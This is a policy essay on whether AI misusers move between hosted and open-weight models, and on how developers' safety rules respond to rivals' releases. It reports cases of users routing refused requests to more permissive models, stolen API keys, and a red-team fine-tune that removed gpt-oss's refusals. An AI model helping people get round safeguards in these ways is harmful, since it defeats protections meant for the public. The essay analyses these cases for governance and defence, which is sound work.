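In Anthropic's clearest case, too, requests moved rather than people. A platform let dozens of life scientists use Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Some were virologists doing research that Anthropic considered dangerous, though it did not claim they meant harm. The platform's developer had a competitor's model answer the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the developer was back within days. The developer then used code, much of it written by Claude, to send biology requests to more permissive models.

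According to Anthropic, Z.ai's researchers wanted leading American models' answers to hacking problems to use in training before GLM-5.3's release. They tried Anthropic's Fable first, gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and regards this conduct as theft, so this is one side's account. If it is accurate, strict safeguards on one closed model led a determined group to less strict closed models.

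Other banned users came back. OpenAI acted against Stop News, a Russian influence operation, in 2024 and found it using ChatGPT again in 2025. By then, the operation also used other companies' tools to make videos, but OpenAI couldn't tell which ones. Part of a Chinese network kept posting on X after OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts. It may have switched to another model, written posts by hand, or published posts it had prepared earlier.

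Threat reports will exaggerate how often banned users return, because a company can catch those who come back but not those who leave. Suppose a company bans 100 people, of whom 15 open new accounts and 85 switch to an open model on their own computers. Its next report might include all 15 who returned and none of the 85 who switched.

### Several models at once

OpenAI said in 2025 that it was increasingly finding misusers who seemed to use more than one model. About half a dozen of Anthropic's cases fit this description. The largest was a network of more than 20 dating apps run by a studio in China. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude played over 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 real users and wrote about 2.36 million messages. A small model from another provider suggested replies for the studio's human workers, and an image-editing model made profile pictures.

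Splitting work among hosted models doesn't necessarily hide it. If three companies each have an independent 30% chance of noticing their part of an operation, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. The other companies benefit only if that company tells them, as Anthropic did with its findings on the dating network.

When misusers run part of their work on a local model, no provider monitors that part. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban interrupted the design work but couldn't switch off the platform. A researcher in China used Claude to develop electronic warfare software and connected the software to a model on an internal network. Both used a local model inside the system itself, where losing access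 would have been most disruptive. A hosted provider can learn from its logs that such a system exists, but not what its owners do with it.

### What criminal services run on

Some criminals sell access to AI that supposedly has no restrictions. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that one of these services, Xanthorox, relied on commercial APIs. Its customers may have thought they had escaped the large developers' monitoring, but their requests were still reaching those companies. If the service had run on open models, the developers would not have seen the requests.

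Anthropic found a group making the opposite substitution. The group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, and stole the customers' Anthropic login details to sell to other resellers. These cases show that a service's name is poor evidence of the model behind it, and that stolen access to Claude has a market even though anyone can download open models for free. They are single cases, so we can't infer from them what most criminal services use.

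The Internet Watch Foundation saw image-abuse offenders choosing open models. These offenders had a cheap substitute and unusually strong reasons to fear being traced, a combination that is rare in the text and hacking cases.

### Why many stay on monitored models

By the end of 2025, capable open models had been available to download for at least a year, yet serious misuse of hosted models continued. In a separate analysis, Anthropic counted 13,873 observations of malicious activity involving its generally available models. One person can account for many observations, so this isn't a count of misusers, but the number is far too high for everyone with bad intentions to have already left hosted models.

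Whether misusers move to a less restricted model depends largely on how easily they can use it. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman et al., 2025) distinguishes models that are available from models that are accessible. It describes asking an audience at an AI event how many had used a language model through a text box and how many had hosted one themselves. Even in that audience, far fewer had hosted one. The paper's example of a misuser is the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel on January 1, 2025, after discussing his plans with ChatGPT. He needed an easy interface more than he needed a model without logs.

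Habit probably also keeps some misusers from switching models. OpenAI banned a romance-scam network, very likely based in Cambodia, that seems to have been defrauding hundreds of people a month. A few of its workers had also asked ChatGPT for tax advice and given their occupation as "scammer," which suggests they weren't comparing its data-retention policy with DeepSeek's.

Other misusers stay with the more restricted model for its quality, and some will commit further crimes to get it. A Russian-speaking extortionist attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a wider effort to get anonymous access to the paid versions of leading models. Theft can also make staying cheaper than switching, because running a large open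 model costs money, while somebody else pays for everything done with a stolen API key. A French-speaking activist who broke into the systems of political parties, media outlets and think tanks ran a month-long campaign this way.

None of this fully explains why two groups described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) used ChatGPT. Both probably operated from China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT and good local models are easy to get. They got around the block and used it to write comments and draw cartoons criticizing American technology policy. One group also used it to criticize American data centers. OpenAI said it could not determine why they had chosen an American model. They may have wanted more natural English or better images, or just used what they knew.

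A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals apparently preferred using a worse model to leaving Claude. Anthropic's filters blocked this work on its better models, so the researcher spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of its weakest. Sonnet 4 was about a year old by then. If open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in general ability, as Epoch AI estimates, several of them were probably better than Sonnet 4, and the researcher could have removed any filters on them.

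### One fall, three explanations

If a developer detects less misuse after a rival publishes an open model, it can't tell why from its own records. The number of cases it detects is the number of misusers, times the share who use its model, times the chance of catching each one. A fall in any of the three lowers the total in the same way. In a hypothetical example, if 100 people misuse a capability, all on the developer's model, and the developer catches 60% of them, it detects 60 cases.

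| | On the developer's model | On the open model | Chance of being caught | Detected | Total misusers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 100 | 0 | 60% | 60 | 100 |
| Deterrence | 50 | 0 | 60% | 30 | 50 |
| Displacement | 50 | 50 | 60% | 30 | 100 |
| Better hiding | 100 | 0 | 30% | 30 | 100 |

A mix of deterrence, displacement and better hiding could also produce the same result. If 10 people give up, 15 switch to the less restricted model, and the other 75 become harder to catch, so that the developer detects only 40% of them, it again detects 30. The developer would want to respond very differently to each cause. If people were deterred, it could reasonably keep doing what works. If half of them switched, its restrictions would no longer protect the public from that half. If they hid better, it would need to improve its monitoring.

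In its September report, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and only one case of misuse of any kind, which involved copying the model. Anthropic cites the models' strong safeguards, which may well have deterred people. But the bird flu researcher ended up on weaker Claude models and Z.ai on Opus 4.6, so some of the misuse had moved to other models. Some may also have gone undetected. Fable was also offline for part of the period, and very few people had access to Mythos.

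The companies differ in how far they generalize from their own users. Anthropic (2025) thought its cases probably reflected wider patterns. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) was more careful, describing OpenAI as only one part of the world of AI and welcoming reports from Google and Anthropic for covering more of it. Even together, the three companies' reports leave out anyone who used only a local model.

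### Evidence that could separate them

Surveys of victims can identify deterrence, because it is the only one of the three explanations under which total misuse falls, but they need to be large. If a scam affects 1% of people a year and the rate then halves, researchers would have to question about 4,700 people before the drop and another 4,700 after to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Victims don't have to know whether the scammer used a model, or which one, as long as the survey covers the whole category of scam. But a survey can't distinguish displacement from better hiding, since the number of victims stays the same in both.

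**Cases that outsiders find first** can reveal that misusers are hiding better. Suppose journalists and other companies independently identify 20 accounts misusing a developer's model. If the developer had already flagged 12 of them, it is probably catching about 60% of such accounts, and if it had flagged only 6, about 30%. The estimate will usually be too high, because an operation careless enough for journalists to notice is also easier for the developer to catch. Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence operations in its report from outside tips, one from a group that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner and the other from OpenAI. A count of all such tips, including those about accounts Anthropic had already flagged, would allow a much better estimate of its detection rate.

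Shared account records can show where banned users go. A tip from OpenAI about someone who had returned to its platform after a ban led Anthropic to a person producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics on Claude. The link between A2Z and Claude also depended on two companies publishing what they knew. If companies compared all their bans instead of occasional cases, they could calculate what share of banned users turn up at another provider within, say, six months. That share would be a minimum estimate of displacement, because users who don't turn up might have stopped, but they might also have hidden better or moved to a local model.

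Company logs and hidden marks can link a piece of content to the model that produced it. ChatGPT wrote a batch of seven short posts for a user connected to the Russian network Rybar, and OpenAI found six of them on X under six different names. Every few months, several companies could check the same sample of an operation's posts against their own logs to see whether the share from each model changes. Posts that match none of the logs would come from people, local models or companies outside the group. Hidden marks in images and audio could narrow down the source further, though mainly for hosted models, because people who run an open model can skip the marking step.

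The style of a text or program is less useful for identifying which model was used. In May 2026, Google reported what it believed was the first criminal use of an AI-developed exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Google's analysts had high confidence that an AI model had helped, because the script contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. They didn't think the model was Google's own Gemini, but they didn't name another.

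Investigators can be wrong about who chose which model even when they have logs. When someone uses a stolen key, the activity is logged under the key owner's name. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, and that DeepSeek did something similar. One of Moonshot's customers, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, thought Kimi was analyzing surveillance footage of a particular person. Such a customer's requests appear in Anthropic's logs even though the customer chose a rival's model. Interviews with offenders could therefore overstate displacement, because some would sincerely name the wrong model.

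The most direct test is to compare misusers' behavior before and after a change, and the Stop News operation allows a small comparison of this kind. After OpenAI and Meta published reports on the operation, the French agency VIGINUM found that the operation's use of AI-generated images had fallen drastically. OpenAI saw a similar fall on ChatGPT. VIGINUM's finding covered the images the operation published, whichever model had made them, so a switch to another image generator can't easily explain the fall unless the new images were harder to recognize as AI. This suggests that the reports deterred the operation. But by 2025 it was also making AI videos with other companies' tools, so it may have switched from images to video. The evidence comes from a single operation, which was responding to publicity rather than to a rival's release.

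Hawkins and colleagues recorded a jump in celebrity models after a rival released Flux. This shows that people took up Flux, but not whether they had been using a monitored model before.

GLM-5.3 would allow a better comparison. It was much better at hacking than earlier open models but probably added little to romance scams, for which those models were already good enough. Suppose that in the months after its release, a developer's detections of hacking fell by 50% and those of romance scams by 10%. If hacking detections would otherwise have followed the same trend as scams, they would have fallen to 90% of their earlier level, so the actual level would be about 44% lower than expected. Misusers moving to GLM-5.3 would be the obvious explanation, unless the developer had changed its cyber safeguards at the same time. To rule that out, researchers would need monthly counts for each kind of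 misuse and the dates of every change to the filters. A selection of notable cases, like the one Anthropic published in September, can't provide that data.

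## How rivals' releases enter developers' decisions and safety rules

Google announced LaMDA, a language model for conversation, in May 2021. In August 2022, it began letting small groups of people try a LaMDA chatbot through AI Test Kitchen, an app with three narrow demonstrations, one of which was supposed to talk only about dogs. Google was still limiting access to small groups when OpenAI released ChatGPT to everybody on November 30.

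Google at first defended its caution. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had told staff that the company had to move more conservatively than a startup because it had more reputation to lose. In January 2023, The New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept and to speed up its ethics reviews. On February 6, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on a lighter version of LaMDA, and gave it to trusted testers. It opened Bard to a public waitlist in the United States and Britain on March 21, 111 days after ChatGPT's release.

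ChatGPT very probably led Google to release Bard sooner. The dates are on record, but Google's motive is partly an inference. Its announcement of Bard didn't mention ChatGPT, and the public knows the presentation only through a newspaper's account, which doesn't establish that Google dropped any particular safeguard. The evidence of a rival's influence is still stronger here than for the end of DALL·E 2's waitlist, where outsiders have little more than the timing.

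That was not necessarily reckless. By March, millions of people had spent months finding out what goes wrong with a public chatbot, and Google could learn from their experience, so part of the risk it accepted was smaller than it had looked in August. But OpenAI's users couldn't find faults specific to Bard, and the trusted testers had only 43 days to look for them before the waitlist opened.

### What the written rules allow

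Google made these decisions case by case. The large developers have since published rules for catastrophic risks, and several of them make a company's precautions depend on what its rivals do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit clause on rivals' releases. OpenAI classes a capability as High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and as Critical if it creates a new kind of risk. It promises not to deploy a High model without sufficient safeguards. But if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI writes, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require." It must first rigorously confirm that such a release has happened, judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective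 than the rival's, with evidence to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it is weak when the rival has published its weights. Users can remove most of an open model's safeguards, so almost any filter on a hosted model is more protective. The main constraint is therefore the condition about overall risk, which depends on *s*, the share of harm that would happen anyway. Suppose OpenAI relaxed a filter so that it stopped 60% of misuse instead of 99%. If nine-tenths of the additional harm would have happened through the rival's model anyway, the change would add about 4% of the harm that an unfiltered model could do. If only half would have happened anyway, it would add about 20%. OpenAI has no reliable way to tell which case applies.

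A rival's release can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments." OpenAI must announce changes it makes under the clause on adjusting safeguards, but that requirement doesn't cover this judgment.

In practice, OpenAI was tightening its safeguards in the summer of 2026. On August 18, four days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI told reporters that it had paused some training, was adding stronger monitoring and was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It cited the break-in at Hugging Face and early signs that its upcoming model, Astra, was reaching the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and promised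 stronger safeguards. This is mildly reassuring about the clause, but it is a weak test of it, because GLM-5.3 was less capable than Astra.

| Company and edition | How rivals matter |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may lower its required safeguards after a rival's less protected release, under the conditions above |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | It promises to delay its most advanced models only if it is clearly ahead or all close competitors are demonstrably careful |
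| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Whether it adopts its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model is a critical risk only if it "uniquely" enables a catastrophic scenario |

Google DeepMind argues in its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its precautions protect society only if every relevant developer takes similar ones. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* rates a model's risk partly by whether it uniquely enables a harmful scenario, so it needs no separate clause about competitors. If a rival's public model already enables that scenario, Meta's model doesn't enable it uniquely, and Meta could give the same model a lower risk rating without changing its rules or announcing anything.

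### Anthropic's change of February 2026

According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to stop training if a model reached a certain threshold, unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy with a third version that no longer contained this commitment. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

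The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* argues that the total risk depends on several developers. If one paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace," and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry.

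An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary. If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

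The first two commitments don't cover the most worrying case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and can't show that everyone else is safe. The second commitment is especially unlikely to apply when there are many competitors. If five competitors each had an independent 80% chance of being demonstrably careful, the chance that all five were would be only 33%. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

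"Highly capable" here also refers only to models that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress, so being very good at hacking doesn't qualify a model.

The reaction to version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was mostly unfavorable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth much. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research organization GovAI, described its authors' initial reaction as "rather negative," but also pointed out that Anthropic was not lowering any existing protection and had added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals.

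The critics are right that a written commitment to pause is meant for times when pausing is hard. Anthropic dropped its commitment because pausing might become hard, and rivals now have one less reason to make the same promise. Anthropic's argument about total risk is sound within its limits, but any developer in a close race can use it, including careless ones.

Six weeks later, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and started Project Glasswing. It had clarified on April 2 that it might pause even in situations the appendix doesn't cover. So Anthropic could still hold back a model without the old promise, at least when it was ahead and had customers for a restricted product. Nobody has yet seen what it would do if it had a dangerous model and a careless competitor was a month behind.

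### How OpenAI decided to publish gpt-oss

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Because it would be unable to monitor or recall the models after release, it first tried to establish the worst case in the laboratory. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) asks whether an attacker could retrain the larger model to reach the High level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether publishing that model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

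To answer them, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, took the role of a technically skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with requests it had learned to refuse, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained it on biology and hacking tasks, using OpenAI's own methods and giving it tools such as a web browser. They didn't publish the retrained versions.

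The biology tests covered practical laboratory knowledge and the ability to find mistakes in procedures. The hacking tests used competition puzzles and small simulated networks. For comparison, the researchers used OpenAI's hosted model o3 and, in biology only, three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open models |
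|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Generally the best, often by little |
| Biology, tests with the nonprofit SecureBio | About equal | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Hacking | Lower on every test where the scores differed | Not compared |

Without hints, every model failed completely on the simulated networks. Extra training hardly improved the model's hacking, mainly because its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or abandoning promising approaches. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. Someone searching a private copy of a program could make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

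These results supported publication in two ways. First, OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High level, so a retrained gpt-oss that did no better overall was probably below it too, and the Safety Advisory Group agreed. Second, on most biology tests, some open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss, so publishing it would add little to what people could download. Only the second argument depended on competitors' releases. Wallace and colleagues wrote that they gave the comparison with other open models more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because so little can be done after weights are public.

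The researchers acknowledged two flaws in the comparison, which bias it in opposite directions. They retrained only their own model, gpt-oss, so they underestimated the worst case for the other open models and overstated how much gpt-oss added. But their training dataset was fairly small and their tools were simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

OpenAI's method was a good way to estimate the most one attacker could do with the model, but it couldn't show how many people would try. For hacking, it also left the question about competitors unanswered. OpenAI relied instead on the model's low absolute skill at hacking, which was reasonable in August 2025 but would not be a year later.

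### When each release adds only a little

OpenAI's second argument rests on marginal risk, the added risk that Kapoor and colleagues use to judge open models. Their method corrected a mistake in some earlier studies, which counted any information a model could provide as a danger of AI, even if a search engine could provide it too. But using the method to decide on releases lets small increases in risk accumulate.

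Suppose every developer may publish a model if it raises the existing risk by no more than 10%. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so after 12 releases that each add the full 10%, the risk is 1.1¹², or about 3.1 times the original level, and nobody has broken the rule. Wallace and colleagues gave the same warning about their own comparison and recommended considering absolute risk as well, because a series of open releases could reach the High or even the Critical level without any clear jump.

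Comparing releases with one another can also leave nobody responsible. If two developers are about to publish equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that its own release will add no danger once the other's is out. If both publish for this reason, the public faces a new danger that neither developer says it contributed to.

Defenders of marginal-risk reasoning have a strong argument where the earlier models are already public. A developer that withholds a model no better than one people can download prevents almost no harm, and its legitimate users lose something. Withholding also can't bring the baseline back down. This argument is about a single decision by a single developer, and it can be correct even if the objection about what happens when every developer decides that way is also correct.

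A second reply is that the risks don't simply add up, because defenses improve in the meantime. An open model that finds flaws in a browser becomes less dangerous once the browser's developers have fixed those flaws and users have updated. Such defenses help much less against sexual deepfakes, because no software update protects the person in the picture.

The most practical answer is to measure from a fixed date. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares the help a model gives with the help available from 2021 tools, and Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. A competitor's release in 2026 can't change either comparison. In the example above, a limit of 50% above the original risk would stop the fifth release, because it would bring the total risk to 1.61 times the starting level.

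But a fixed limit that only one developer respects restrains only that developer. Once a competitor releases a public model that exceeds the limit, the developer faces the original dilemma again, and OpenAI's clause on rivals is one way to resolve it. Developers also have a financial reason to choose release. In Commey's model, a private laboratory weighs its profit against only the share of the harm it bears, whereas society bears all of the harm. A limit would therefore have to bind competitors too.

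### Ways to keep rivals in step

Sharing incident data requires the least from developers. If they reported misuse in a common format, each could learn from the others' users, and a developer that saw less misuse in its own logs could check whether the same kind was rising elsewhere. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) calls for common measurements and incident-reporting protocols. Such data would restore some of the learning that a rival's release takes away, but it would not restore the restraint that is also lost.

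Developers could go further and agree on shared stages, with none of them widening access to a new capability until all have met the same conditions. OpenAI's informal coordination over GPT-2 kept full-size copies from the public for about six months. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up. The proposal addresses much larger dangers than those of an image generator preview, but it is structured like a staged rollout for the whole industry.

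An agreed stage protects the public only until someone outside the agreement catches up. If the leading closed developers agreed to hold back a hacking capability for a year, an open model would probably have it after about six months, based on the lag the UK AI Security Institute measured. The rest of the wait would then be largely pointless, though the developers could still get a good deal done in the first six months.

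Agreements between competitors also raise an antitrust problem. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on September 11 that Altman had discussed with staff a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories. A week later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

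Both positions are easier to understand if sharing information is separated from agreeing to delay a product. Companies can exchange reports of break-ins and still compete as before. An agreement to delay a product deprives customers of it for a while, which is much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent, even if the companies have a good reason. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for sharing incident data, but it seems a weak basis for a joint pause that would delay billions of dollars in sales.

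Governments can avoid this problem by setting the conditions themselves. An American executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But that same month, the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice. Thirty days is long enough to test what a model can do but too short to learn how people misuse it, and the public would not be using the model during that time anyway.

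Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would give the government formal powers to block dangerous models. None had become law by December 4. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Mandatory approval would solve the problem Anthropic cited in February, at least among American companies, because a careful developer would no longer fall behind a careless one.

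An American law wouldn't solve the problem for open weights published abroad. Congress can forbid an American company to release a model, but it can't make the Chinese developer Z.ai withdraw a file that people around the world have already copied. The most capable open-weight models of 2026 came from Chinese developers. A strict American law could even reduce the value of American restraint if it slowed domestic developers and let foreign ones decide when everyone gets a given capability.

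Domestic law can still apply to inference providers, the companies that host and run models for others, when the models are foreign. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments place security requirements on these providers as well as on developers. None of the providers used in Epoch AI's Firefox study blocked the work. Requirements to monitor for abuse and verify customers would make a foreign open model harder for casual misusers to exploit and would create some of the logs its developer never had. They would do little about a state agency or criminal group with its own servers, or about a hosting company in a country without such rules.
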